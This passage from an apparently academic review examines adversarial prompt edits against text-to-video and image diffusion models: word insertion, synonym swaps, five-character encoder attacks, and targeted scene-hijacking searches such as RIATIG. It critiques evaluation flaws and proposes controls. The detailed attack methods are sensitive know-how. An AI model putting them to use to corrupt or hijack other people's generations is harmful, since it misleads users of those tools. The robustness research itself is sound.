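| Substitution | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| Deletion | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 21.8 |
| Reordering | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.9 |

Deleting the most important word lowers the score about as much as replacing it with a random one, so the damage comes mainly from losing the original word. Most other words matter little. The first word of these prompts is usually "a", which explains why deleting it lowers the score by only 2.4 points. Reordering does little damage anywhere, which suggests that either ModelScope or the ViCLIP scorer is only weakly sensitive to word order.

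Insertion seems to work everywhere, but its comparison with the other edits may not be fair. The 25.1 for insertion at the front comes from the full 64-query search. Li and colleagues don't state how many random words they tried for each substitution, and deleting a particular word leaves only one possible prompt. So the table may compare the worst of 64 insertions with a single attempt at some of the other edits.

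Li and colleagues found it surprising that an added word works best at the front, even better than next to the most important word. A possible explanation is that ModelScope's text encoder, CLIP, is causal, so a word at the front can change the vector of every word after it. A word at the end can't change the vector for "panda", although it can still draw some of the video's attention away from it. Position might matter less on CogVideoX and Open-Sora, whose T5 encoder isn't causal, but the study didn't test position on those models.

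The source of the random words also made some difference. Words from GloVe's list lowered the score by 25.1 points, words from the vocabulary of ModelScope's own encoder by 23.1, and words from the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 by 20.6. Knowing the encoder's vocabulary therefore doesn't seem to help an attacker. Unusual words may do more damage, since GloVe's list includes many rare words, while only 3,641 of GPT-2's words passed spell-checking and most of those were common.

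Li and colleagues also compared the parts of speech of the most damaging inserted words with those of the full word list. Nouns were overrepresented among the words that most damaged content, and both nouns and verbs among those that most damaged motion.

### Would anyone notice the change?

Li and colleagues describe their edits as imperceptible. The strongest example is the change from "drinking" to "drink" that removed the panda from CogVideoX's video. A reader would take both prompts as the same request, and a hurried user or someone still learning English could easily type the second. WordNet lists words in their basic form, so the search often strips an ending without changing the meaning, as in "a bigfoot walk in the snowstorm" and "a sushi chef roll sushi".

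Even this example changes more than one word, because the altered prompt also has "paris" in lowercase. CogVideoX's T5 encoder is case-sensitive, so it received two changes, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

Many of the other synonyms are easy to spot. "A cow running to join a herd of its kind" became "a moo-cow lam to conjoin a herd of its kind". "Lam" is slang for running away, so each replacement makes some sense by itself, but no one would write the sentence. "A kangaroo boxing with another kangaroo" became "a kangaroo package with another kangaroo", because WordNet also lists the sense of "box" that means putting things into boxes. "A koala bear playing piano in the forest" became "a koala bear run pianoforte in the wood". The filters compare words by similarity and part of speech, which evidently isn't enough to check whether a word fits its sentence.

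Added words stand out even more. A reader would immediately notice the extra word in "microwave a dog running happily" or "bouillabaisse a squirrel eating a burger", and misspelling it only makes it look like a typing error. The study did not test whether people could spot the changes.

This weakens the scenario of a malicious autocomplete plug-in. If users see the altered prompt, they'll probably delete "microwave". If the software hides the prompt, the attacker doesn't need a small change and could replace the whole text. The edits matter more as a test of ordinary reliability, and "drink" is a much better test than "microwave" because people often make that kind of mistake.

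Zhu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *VARI*, use a stricter standard for preserving meaning. They study how HunyuanVideo 1.5 responds to different wordings of one request. One might put a boy in front of a bench, for example, and another the bench behind the boy. A language model writes the new wordings, and a second one rejects any that adds, removes or changes an object, a number, an action or a spatial relation. Human checkers reviewed 100 groups of five wordings and found that 97 kept the same meaning throughout.

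### When the model is only doing what the text asks

How often a lower semantic score only means that the model followed the altered prompt depends on the kind of edit.

Swapping in a synonym changes part of the request. In two of the study's examples, "panda" became "ailurus", the genus of the red panda, which is a different animal from the black-and-white panda. A model that interprets the word correctly should therefore generate something else, and the score against the original prompt should fall. This swap should be treated like the replacement of "pandas" with "women", which Li and colleagues hesitate to call a successful attack. The "drink" example leaves the request unchanged, so a missing panda there is a real failure.

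Adding a noun to a prompt leaves the original request in place. If the prompt is "murrelet a koala bear playing piano in the forest", a reasonable video still has the koala, the piano and the forest, whether or not it also has a seabird. A video with only a seabird is missing most of what the user asked for. A video with the seabird beside the koala arguably follows the prompt exactly, but its score may fall because the extra bird makes it less similar to the original description. The semantic score can't check whether each item in the original prompt appears in the video, so someone would have to do that to tell these cases apart.

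An added verb can make a prompt describe less motion. One attack on HunyuanVideo changed "a dog playing in park" to "snoozes a dog playing in park". The new prompt describes the dog as both snoozing and playing, so a video of a sleeping dog would reasonably match part of it.

The results on parts of speech suggest that the models respond to the meaning of the added words. Nouns worked best, which would be hard to explain if the attack worked by scrambling the prompt embedding. A noun names something the model can draw, which then competes with the koala for space in the frame. The misspelling results also support this explanation, since misspelling makes the added word harder to recognise and reduced the damage on all four models. Yet the misspelled words still lowered ModelScope's score by 19.8 points. Either the encoder can still recognise words like "dIffsuer", or much of that loss is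 unrelated to their meaning.

### How much of the loss comes from picking the worst video?

The benchmark's filter may have inflated the starting scores a little. The attack generates up to 64 videos, whose quality depends partly on their starting noise, and keeps the worst. Both steps would produce some drop in score even if the edits had no effect.

The benchmark's contribution looks small. Deleting the first word, usually "a", lowered ModelScope's score by only 2.4 points, and an attack adapted from image generators, which appends five characters to the prompt, lowered HunyuanVideo's by less than one. Both tests generated a new video for each edited prompt, and neither picked the worst of many videos. If the original scores had depended heavily on lucky noise, these drops would have been larger.

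Picking the worst of 64 is a bigger concern. Li and colleagues list the resolution, frame rate, clip length and number of denoising steps for each model, but they don't mention a random seed, which determines the starting noise. If the noise changed with every query, some of the winning words were picked only because the noise happened to produce a bad video. If the noise stayed the same, the words did cause the differences between videos. But even a harmless word can change how the denoising proceeds, and a word that ruins the video with one seed might do nothing with the next. In either case, ordinary users might not see the reported loss, because they typically get new noise each time.

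The study's test of different query budgets makes a rough check possible. The calculation below is the author's own and doesn't appear in the paper. Suppose the words have no effect, and losses vary at random from video to video, with many small ones and a few large ones. Under a standard distribution of that shape (an exponential one), the largest loss among $n$ videos is on average

$$\mu+\sigma\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

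where $\mu$ is the average loss for one video and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the losses vary. The values $\mu=1.1$ and $\sigma=6.4$ fit the reported losses closely.

| Queries | Reported loss on ModelScope | Loss expected from picking the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 32 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

So picking the worst video could account for the entire 25-point loss, with the average added word lowering the score by only about one point. This check isn't proof, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and only four results to match, and the same pattern would appear if most words were harmless and a few did real damage. No one has reported how much ModelScope's scores vary when the prompt stays the same. The check does show that the loss after 64 queries is a poor guide to the effect of a typical added word.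 The loss also shows no sign of levelling off, so a search with 128 queries would probably report a larger one.

Other results suggest that the words do have some effect. With the same 64 queries, adding a word at the front of the prompt lowered the score by 25.1 points, compared with 20.0 at the end. Luck alone wouldn't make one position more damaging than the other. The two-word search is more informative because its final choice comes from only 48 videos. The formula predicts a loss of about 23 points from luck, but the actual loss was 30, so the first word seems to have kept lowering the score after the attacker added a second.

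The misspelling variant offers a similar clue because it starts from a word already selected as the most damaging and generates new videos for its misspellings. The worst of eight misspellings lowered the score by 16.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the worst of eight random words. With 32 attempts each, the drops were 23.3 and 20.3 points. The selected words thus kept an advantage of three to five points even when misspelled. Their true effect could be larger, since misspelling hides some of their meaning. But if every video used the same starting noise, the advantage might not hold with a different seed.

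Newer models also vary a good deal without an attack. Zhu and colleagues tested HunyuanVideo 1.5 on groups of five equivalent wordings, using VBench's measures of content. The average score was 68.3, but the average for the worst wording in each group was 61.3. In 11.4% of the groups, at least one wording passed while another failed. These scores aren't directly comparable with T2VAttack's semantic score, which uses a different scale. Still, picking the worst of five harmless wordings lowered the average by seven points, so picking the worst of 64 could lower it considerably more.

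The missing control is to generate 64 videos from each unchanged prompt, each with a new random seed, and keep the lowest score. If the average loss on ModelScope were about 25 points, the added words would have had no measurable effect; if it were 10, they would account for about 15 points. The control would require 6,720 videos for the 105 content prompts, as many as the attack.

A second test would show whether a winning word does damage in general. It would generate videos from the original and altered prompts with the same ten new seeds, then compare the average scores without picking out the worst video. Zhu and colleagues also share seeds across wordings when they build their training data, so that differences between videos reflect the wording more directly. For the 105 content prompts, the test would need 2,100 videos, less than a third of the number the attack used.

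## Do text-encoder attacks on image models carry over to video?

Text-encoder attacks on image models did not carry over to video in the most direct test. Li and colleagues ran an attack that moves a prompt's embedding as far as possible on their four video models, and semantic scores fell by at most 3.3 points from about 80. They conclude that the embedding's movement and the video's content are decoupled. Their data support a weaker claim, that the distance an embedding moves poorly predicts the damage to the video.

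The question matters because an attack that needs only the text encoder takes less compute. It generates no videos during the search, whereas the word-insertion attack generates 64 for each prompt.

### Five characters chosen without generating an image

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, designed the attack for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. An earlier method had needed about 10,000 queries to find one adversarial prompt. Their attacker has a copy of the encoder but never runs the image generator. The attacker adds one "word" of up to five characters to the prompt, choosing the characters that solve

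$$\min_{X'}\ \cos\big(\phi(X),\,\phi(X')\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the text encoder, $X$ the original prompt and $X'$ the prompt with the extra characters. One minus this cosine is the displacement, a measure of how far the embedding has moved. Li and colleagues call the attack QueryFreeAdv.

Zhuang and colleagues tried three search methods. A greedy search scores candidate characters and keeps the five that lower the cosine similarity most. A genetic algorithm runs for 50 rounds with 20 candidate strings in each, and mutates candidates to make new ones. Projected gradient descent treats the choice of token as continuous and takes 100 gradient steps.

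The test used 20 simple prompts written by ChatGPT, with ten images per prompt. The metric was the CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the original prompt.

| Characters added | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.277 |
| Five random characters | 0.271 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.226 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 |

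The genetic algorithm lowered the score by 27% and random characters by only 2%, so most of the drop came from the search. For a prompt describing a black bicycle against a brick wall, the search found five characters starting with a capital E, and the images seemed related to the robot film *WALL-E*. The combination of "wall" and "E" doesn't seem to explain the lower score, because adding only the letter E left it about the same (0.297, against 0.293 for the original prompt). Adding "WALLE" also barely changed it (0.291), while the full five characters lowered it to 0.217.

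Twenty prompts is a small sample, and the study reports average scores, not a success rate. The attack exploits CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP is also used to score the images. Still, the example images show real changes of subject. Zhuang and colleagues concluded that the image generator's weakness is rooted in its text encoder.

### Learning which words to change

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacks the whole generator, not just the text encoder. Its method, Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models, generates an image in every round and follows the gradient from that image back to the prompt, so it needs the model's weights.

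To follow a gradient they had to get around the lack of any word halfway between two others. For each position $k$ in the prompt, the attack learns a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary. A formula called the Gumbel-Softmax turns these scores into weights:

$$p_{k,i}=\frac{\exp\big((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/\gamma\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\gamma\big)}$$

The $g_{k,i}$ are random numbers that make the search explore different words, and $\gamma$ is a temperature. The encoder receives the weighted average of all the word vectors. At a high temperature, this average blends many words. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on one word, so the result is close to a real prompt. Because the weights always change smoothly with the scores, the attack can adjust the scores by gradient descent.

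A classifier built from CLIP then sorts each image into one of 1,000 categories, such as "stingray" or "warthog". The loss pushes the correct category's score below that of the highest-scoring wrong category. A mask protects the subject noun, and two other loss terms favour fluent prompts that stay close in meaning to the original. After 100 rounds, the attacker draws 100 ordinary prompts from the learned weights and tests them.

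| Prompts | Edit | Success rate | Similarity to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Learned | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | Learned | 81.2% | 0.84 |

The short prompts all follow the pattern "A photo of a stingray", and random edits already succeed on most of them. The long prompts provide stronger evidence because learned edits succeeded nearly twice as often as random ones, although they also changed the text more.

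These rates probably overstate how often the generator fails to follow its prompt. One successful attack changed "a photo of a stingray" to "a photo of a stingray and a vulture". An image showing both animals follows the new prompt, but the classifier assigns only one label, and the attack counts as a success if that label is "vulture". The rate also counts categories, with 100 prompts sampled for each, and the definition doesn't specify whether one successful prompt was enough for a category to count.

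The study's explanation of how an added noun displaces the subject is more useful. Du and colleagues began generating an image from the prompt "a photo of a silver salmon", then switched early in the process to "a photo of a feather". The result was a feather in the shape of a salmon. When they switched to "magician" instead, no magician appeared. So the early steps fix an outline, and later steps can fill it only with something of a similar shape. Some objects also form sooner than others, and in their account the one that forms first sets the outline.

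Concepts can compete even when the text encoder processes them separately. In one test, prompts for a mountain and a peafowl were encoded separately, and the two embeddings were then joined. Neither text could affect the other's vectors, yet almost nothing of the mountain appeared in the image. This single example is some evidence that the weakness doesn't lie only in the encoder. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) also attributes part of the vulnerability to the denoising network.

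### Typing errors and newer image models

An attacker can also choose errors that people make by accident. According to Li and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) tests image models with common typing errors and look-alike characters. The risk to ordinary users, though, depends on the damage from a typical error, which can be much smaller than the damage from one an attacker selects.

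QueryFreeAdv's experiment gives a rough idea of that difference. Five random characters lowered the CLIP score by 0.006, while five chosen ones lowered it by up to 0.074. A typo inside an important word could do more harm than random characters, because it can damage the word itself. Changing "drinking" to "drink" did remove the panda from CogVideoX's video, but a search found that change too.

More recent work on Stable Diffusion includes *CAHS-Attack* (2025), which uses CLIP to guide a black-box search for damaging prompts. Evidence on other image generators is thinner. The supplement to *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* shows images that Midjourney and DALL·E 2 made from its attack prompts, such as "a photo of a rooster and a minion". These examples suggest that some edits learned on one model also work on others, but they don't show how often. For newer image generators such as FLUX, which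 use T5, the closest evidence comes from research on removing unsafe content rather than from attacks of this kind.

### The test on four video models

Li and colleagues adapted QueryFreeAdv to each video model's encoder and kept its five-character limit. They ran all three searches. The table gives the strongest result for each model. A negative loss means the score rose.

| Model | Encoder attacked | Loss of semantic score | Loss of temporal score |
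|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 0.8 | −1.4 |

These effects are small. Deleting the first word of the prompt, usually "a", lowered ModelScope's semantic score by 2.4 points, so the best of the three searches did little more harm than deleting that word. On Open-Sora, all three searches increased the measured motion, by up to 4.3 points. Zhuang and colleagues included five random characters as a comparison, but Li and colleagues report no results for one, so even the 3.3 points might have nothing to do with the search.

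The strongest search on each model lowered the CLIP score of Stable Diffusion, an image model, by 27%, but the semantic score of ModelScope, a video model, by only 4%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different scorers. The genetic algorithm did the most damage on Stable Diffusion and the greedy search the least, but the greedy search did the most on ModelScope.

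A switch from CLIP to T5 can't explain this, because ModelScope also uses CLIP. ModelScope builds on Stable Diffusion and adds layers that relate one frame to the next, and those layers might correct a disturbance that would ruin a single image. The test prompts could also be a cause, because Li and colleagues kept only prompts that all four video models handled well, and these may be harder to disturb. Another possible cause is that ModelScope uses a larger version of CLIP than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does.

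Running the adapted attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Li and colleagues' prompts would help separate these causes. If the CLIP score again fell by about a quarter, the prompts could be ruled out as the cause, and the video model could be examined next. If the score hardly fell, the test would provide little evidence about video in particular.

### Are the embedding and the video decoupled?

Li and colleagues looked for the reason on ModelScope by comparing each attack's displacement with its damage.

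| Attack on ModelScope | Average displacement | Loss of semantic score | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueryFreeAdv, greedy | 0.23 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| QueryFreeAdv, genetic | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| QueryFreeAdv, gradient | 0.14 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Word insertion | 0.21 | 25.1 | not reported |

The five characters moved the embedding about as far as an inserted word did, but the word was linked to a loss roughly eight times as large. Within each version of QueryFreeAdv, the prompts whose embeddings moved furthest were no more likely to produce damaged videos. The rank correlations between embedding movement and video damage were all close to zero, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

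The decoupling can't be literal, because the prompt affects the frames only through its embedding. Any effect an inserted word had on ModelScope's videos came from changing that embedding. The comparison can show only that how far the embedding moved doesn't predict the outcome, and it has problems even as evidence for that.

Besides having a different objective, QueryFreeAdv adds meaningless characters, chosen without seeing a video, while the other attack adds a real word and keeps the worst of 64 videos. The fit to ModelScope's query budgets suggested that this selection could account for most of the 25-point loss. If it does, a typical inserted word causes a loss of only about one point, less than QueryFreeAdv's 3.3.

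Word position explains little of the gap. In a separate test of word positions, Li and colleagues found a loss of 20.0 points for a word at the end of the prompt, again after choosing from many videos. Sorting the existing results by type of edit and selection method shows how many comparisons are missing.

| Edit to the prompt (ModelScope) | Chosen at random | Chosen by displacement | Chosen by video score |
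|---|---|---|---|
| Five characters | Missing | 3.3 | Missing |
| One word at the end | Missing | Missing | 20.0 |
| One word at the front | Missing | Missing | 25.1 |

Filling the random and displacement columns would take only 105 videos per cell, one for each content prompt. The missing cell on the right would take 6,720, because it repeats the 64-video search for each prompt, using character strings instead of words. If strings chosen by video score also caused a drop of about 20 points, feedback from the video would explain the difference. If the drop were only a few points, the kind of edit would matter more than the feedback.

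### How much can the correlations show?

The correlations avoid some of these problems because each one compares prompts within a single attack. But they use only about 105 prompts, so they are imprecise. For the observed value of 0.08, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.27. The data rule out a strong relationship between displacement and damage for these edits, but not a weak one.

A narrow range of displacements would weaken the correlation further. QueryFreeAdv pushes every prompt as far as five characters allow, so most displacements may be similar. Suppose the correlation across all kinds of edits were $r$, and QueryFreeAdv's displacements had only a fraction $u$ of the full spread. The expected correlation within QueryFreeAdv, by a standard correction from statistics, would be

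$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r=0.5$ and $u=1/3$, this gives 0.19, which is still within the interval around 0.08. Similarly, height and basketball skill are related in the whole population, but much less clearly among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

Noise in the scores can also weaken the observed correlation. Based on the fit to the query budgets, scores vary by about 6.4 points between single videos. If the true effects of the five characters varied by 2 points from prompt to prompt, even a perfect relationship with displacement would appear as a correlation of about 0.3. Both calculations use assumed values, so they show only that a relationship could be hidden, not that one exists.

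The insertion attack would allow a better test. It tried 64 words on each of 105 prompts, which gives 6,720 edited prompts, each with a scored video. Anyone with the logs could run the edited prompts through CLIP and compare each one's displacement with its video's score, without generating new videos. The displacements should cover a wider range because the words weren't chosen for displacement, and every edit would be of the same kind. Comparing words within each prompt would also control for some prompts being harder than others.

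### Why direction can matter more than distance

The formula for classifier-free guidance shows what a changed embedding does at each denoising step. Let $c$ be the original prompt embedding and $c'$ the altered one. Writing the guided prediction for each and subtracting gives

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c')-\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,c)=w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\big)$$

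The prediction for the empty prompt is the same in both cases, so it cancels. That leaves the change in the conditional prediction, which the sampler multiplies by the guidance scale $w$ (6, for example).

The displacement of the embedding doesn't appear on the right-hand side. What counts is how strongly the denoising network reacts to it. For a small change $\delta=c'-c$, the reaction is approximately

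$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\approx J\delta$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the network's sensitivities to each number in the embedding. Suppose the network multiplies movement in one direction by 5 and movement in another by 0.1. Two changes of the same length, 0.2, would then alter the guided prediction by $6\times5\times0.2=6$ and $6\times0.1\times0.2=0.12$. One has fifty times the effect of the other, though both moved the embedding equally far. QueryFreeAdv searches for a large $\delta$ and never measures $J$.

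The multiplication by $w$ is exact only while both versions share the same noisy latent. After the first step the latents differ, so the predictions for the empty prompt no longer cancel. A small early difference can then grow or fade over the remaining steps.

A large change in the video isn't necessarily harmful either. A different embedding might give the panda another cup or move it to another table, and the video would still fit the prompt. The semantic score falls only if the change removes something the scorer associates with the prompt, and some changes may even raise it.

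Du and colleagues' ablations offer evidence from images. With only 50 rounds of learning, their edits to long prompts succeeded 68.7% of the time at a similarity of 0.97, measured with CLIP's text embeddings. Random edits moved the prompts further, to a similarity of 0.94, but succeeded only 41.4% of the time, so the choice of edit mattered more than the distance. When Du and colleagues removed both constraints on the prompt, similarity fell to 0.37 and the success rate reached 91.3%, compared with 81.2% at a similarity of 0.84. These results are consistent with distance mattering overall but predicting little among edits of similar size.

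A single distance also hides which tokens have changed. Because CLIP's encoder is causal, characters added at the end can't change the vectors for "panda" and "coffee", only take attention from them. If the new tokens receive a share $a$ of the attention at some location in the frame, then, leaving aside the end marker and padding, the output of the first cross-attention layer there becomes

$$o'=(1-a)\,o+a\,v$$

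where $o$ is the old output and $v$ is the average contribution of the new tokens. At $a=0.05$, 95% of the old signal remains. A suffix could thus shift a summary of the whole sentence while barely affecting what the video model reads about the panda. Stable Diffusion's encoder has the same one-way structure, however, and the attack worked there, so this can't be the full explanation.

### Does a successful attack make the model answer an easier prompt?

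Kang and Zwicker offer another way to think about what makes an edit harmful. They say that a model that fails on a difficult prompt usually makes a good video of an easier one, which they call the default prompt. This is the original prompt with the difficult part deleted or relaxed. For example, when they asked for a tall sandcastle that a wave washes flat, the model returned a sandcastle on a beach with no wave.

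To check this, they generated videos from default prompts alone, one prompt for each of eight categories of difficulty. A judge found the expected default scene in all eight videos for late events and in six of eight for rare combinations. The check was not very informative for negations, because a highway can be empty by chance. These numbers are small, and they are stronger evidence that the default prompt produces such scenes than that every failure matches one.

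An adversarial edit might work the same way, by weakening one part of the prompt until the model follows only the rest. When "drink" replaced "drinking", the panda disappeared from CogVideoX's video, as expected if the model had followed only the part about coffee in a Paris cafe. The averages on ModelScope also fit this explanation. Deleting the most important word lowered the score by 21.8 points, close to the 25.1 for the worst inserted word. A search that only maximises displacement wouldn't necessarily weaken the subject. But Kang and Zwicker didn't test adversarial prompts, and a video could lose its panda by chance or for other reasons. A direct test would be to generate videos from prompts with the subject removed and check whether the attacked videos look more like these than like the originals.

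Their comparison of how far the difficult part moves the prediction with how far the whole prompt does, which they call demand, could also test the guidance argument. As a formula, it is

$$D=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\frac{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^\circ)\rVert}{\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\rVert}$$

where $c^\circ$ is the embedding of the default prompt and $S$ is a set of denoising steps. Replacing $c^\circ$ with the attacked embedding $c'$ would measure how strongly the denoiser reacts to an attack, at about a quarter of the cost of generating a video.

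If this reaction predicted damage better than displacement did, QueryFreeAdv's weakness would be that it measures displacement. The reaction probably wouldn't predict damage perfectly, because demand measures size and not direction, and its correlations with ordinary failures were modest, at most 0.35 in absolute value.

Kang and Zwicker tested, on ordinary prompts, whether the text-encoder distance between a full prompt and its default prompt predicts which rare combinations will fail. On two of their three video models, it did no better than random guessing. This result independently supports Li and colleagues' narrower point, since the test involved no attack and no selection of the worst video.

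### Does T5 make prompts harder to disturb?

CLIP and T5 may also respond differently to the same edit. Choi and Yoon (2026) discuss this in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, which aims to stop image generators from producing nudity and violence. Some older safety methods edit the prompt embedding to remove an unwanted concept. Following earlier work, Choi and Yoon argue that CLIP keeps a word's meaning mostly in its own token, while T5 spreads it into neighbouring tokens. Editing one part of a T5 embedding would then leave traces of the concept elsewhere.

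Their own check compares the embeddings of nudity-related prompts, which were similar in CLIP but more varied in T5. This measures how closely whole prompts cluster, so it only indirectly supports the claim about neighbouring tokens.

The experimental results are mixed. On a version of FLUX that uses eight denoising steps, 64.6% of 79 test prompts produced nudity. An embedding edit called SAFREE left that rate unchanged, and another called Semantic Surgery lowered it only to 62.0%. On a four-step model with the same architecture, SAFREE lowered the rate from 70.9% to 57.0%, and Semantic Surgery lowered it to 50.6%. On a second set of 400 prompts, Semantic Surgery made almost no difference to either model. Both models read T5 embeddings, so an edit's effect doesn't depend on the encoder alone.

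The leak of meaning between tokens could make attacks on video models harder or easier. If neighbouring tokens also carry the meaning of "panda", the model can still get it from them when an attack disturbs one token. But T5 isn't causal, so five characters at the end of a prompt can alter the vectors of all the earlier words.

The video results don't indicate whether T5 protects "panda" or exposes it. QueryFreeAdv lowered the two T5 models' scores by 2.8 and 2.4 points and the CLIP model's by 3.3. Word insertion lowered them by 24.7, 30.1 and 25.1 points respectively. The three models also differ in size, training data and architecture, so these small gaps can't isolate the encoder's effect. Choi and Yoon studied only image generators and tested neither attack. Measuring how far each original word's vector moves under the same edit would show which it does, and requires only the two text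 encoders.

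## Can an attacker choose what the video shows instead?

No published experiment seems to show an attacker getting a chosen scene from a text-to-video model by making a small change to a harmless prompt. Researchers have done this on image generators, with success rates from about 18% to 90%. The rate depends largely on how much of the prompt the attacker may rewrite and on what counts as success. One study put chosen content into generated videos, but its attacker tampered with the model's training.

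### Three outcomes that look alike

An attacker might want the prompt "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" to produce a video with a horse in the panda's place. The attack succeeds only if the video shows the horse and no panda. A video of an empty cafe departs from the prompt but lacks the horse, and a video of both animals adds the horse without removing the panda. Even a video with only the horse is evidence of control only if the attacker named the horse before seeing any videos, because anyone who generates 64 videos can pick one afterwards and call it the target.

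Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, built part of this distinction into their scoring. Their attack on Stable Diffusion adds a few tokens to the end of a prompt to swap one noun for another. An image scores +1 if it matches the target prompt, −1 if it matches the original, and 0 otherwise. When they tried to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin, some images showed people in a forest and others showed a cabin and a backpack. Both kinds scored 0. The attack searches for the prompt $X'$ that maximises

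$$S(X')=w_t\cos\big(H(Y),H(X')\big)-w_s\cos\big(H(X),H(X')\big)$$

where $X$ is the original prompt, $Y$ is the target prompt, and $H$ joins CLIP's vectors for all the tokens into one long vector. The weights $w_t$ and $w_s$ were both 1 in the main experiments. Setting $w_t=0$ leaves only the push away from the original, which is an untargeted attack.

Distance in the text encoder predicted damage to videos poorly, so an attack on a T2V model would do better to score the video itself. The following version is an adaptation for illustration, not a published attack:

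$$J(X')=\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(Y),E_v(G(X'))\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(X),E_v(G(X'))\big)$$

As before, $G(X')$ is the video, and $E_t$ and $E_v$ are ViCLIP's text and video encoders. The similarities in the table are invented but lie in ViCLIP's usual range.

| Video | Similarity to panda prompt | Similarity to horse prompt | $J$ | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda in the cafe (no attack) | 0.29 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 80 |
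| Empty cafe | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 47 |
| Panda and horse | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 71 |
| Horse in the cafe | 0.20 | 0.29 | +0.09 | 55 |

T2VAttack's synonym search stops when the semantic score falls below 50. It would stop at the video of the empty cafe, which contains no horse, but continue past the video that a targeted attacker wants.

$J$ can also mislead. The empty cafe scores 0.08 higher than the unattacked video, but its similarity to the horse prompt is lower (0.16 against 0.20), so the whole gain comes from losing the panda. A clip of pure noise, with both similarities near zero, would tie with the video of both animals. Evaluations of targeted attacks should therefore report the similarity to the target separately and compare it with the similarity the model achieves when prompted directly for a horse.

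### RIATIG's genetic search

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RIATIG*, start from a picture the attacker wants and look for a prompt that produces it without describing it plainly:

$$\max_{X'}\ S_i\big(G(X'),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_t(X',Y)>\eta$$

Here $G$ is an image generator, $y$ is the target image and $Y$ is its plain description. $S_i$ is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the generated and target images, $D_t$ is the distance between its vectors for the new prompt and $Y$, and $\eta$ is the minimum distance allowed. RIATIG requires the new prompt to differ from the target's description, whereas T2VAttack requires it to stay close to the user's request. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes RIATIG's approach as the opposite of attacks that make small changes to a prompt. RIATIG is therefore weak evidence about whether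 someone could hijack another person's prompt with a small edit.

The search begins with an unrelated caption. When the target was a picture of a clock flying in a blue sky, one starting caption described a red double-decker bus. The program makes 300 mutated copies of the caption and generates an image from each. It keeps the 25 prompts whose images look most like the target, splices pairs of them into new sentences, mutates these, and repeats with 50 prompts per round. A mutation can be a typing error, a look-alike character or a new word related to the target, though the program filters out the most closely related words. The last step tries different prepositions to make the prompt read more naturally.

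Liu and colleagues gave each image to ViLT, a model that matches pictures with captions, along with the correct caption and 99 random ones. They counted the attack as successful if ViLT ranked the correct caption first. This happened in 9 of 10 attempts on DALL·E mini and in all 10 on both DALL·E 2 and an unofficial version of Google's Imagen. They found the DALL·E 2 prompts on an open substitute and then tried them on OpenAI's service. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, so a larger run on DALL·E mini, with 45 successes in 50, is more informative. Using ViLT to measure success is a strength because a different model, CLIP, guided the search, but ranking the correct caption above 99 random ones is an easy test.

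Many of the prompts still name the target. For example, "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe" is a misspelled request for a flying clock. Others are less direct, such as one that mentions Baruntse, a Himalayan peak. Only 20% of the prompts passed the writing checker Grammarly, which doesn't fit well with calling them natural.

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues also adapted TextFooler, the synonym method behind T2VAttack's substitution attack, to aim at a target image. It failed in all 30 attempts on the three large models. Replacing words in a caption about a bus with synonyms is unlikely to produce a clock, so this method may be enough to spoil a video but not to choose what it shows instead.

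A genetic search would also be slow on video. Generating the first 300 candidates would take about four hours on the smaller CogVideoX model, at 49 seconds per clip, and more than ten days on HunyuanVideo, at 50 minutes per clip. Each later round would add 50 more videos.

### Steering Stable Diffusion with gradients

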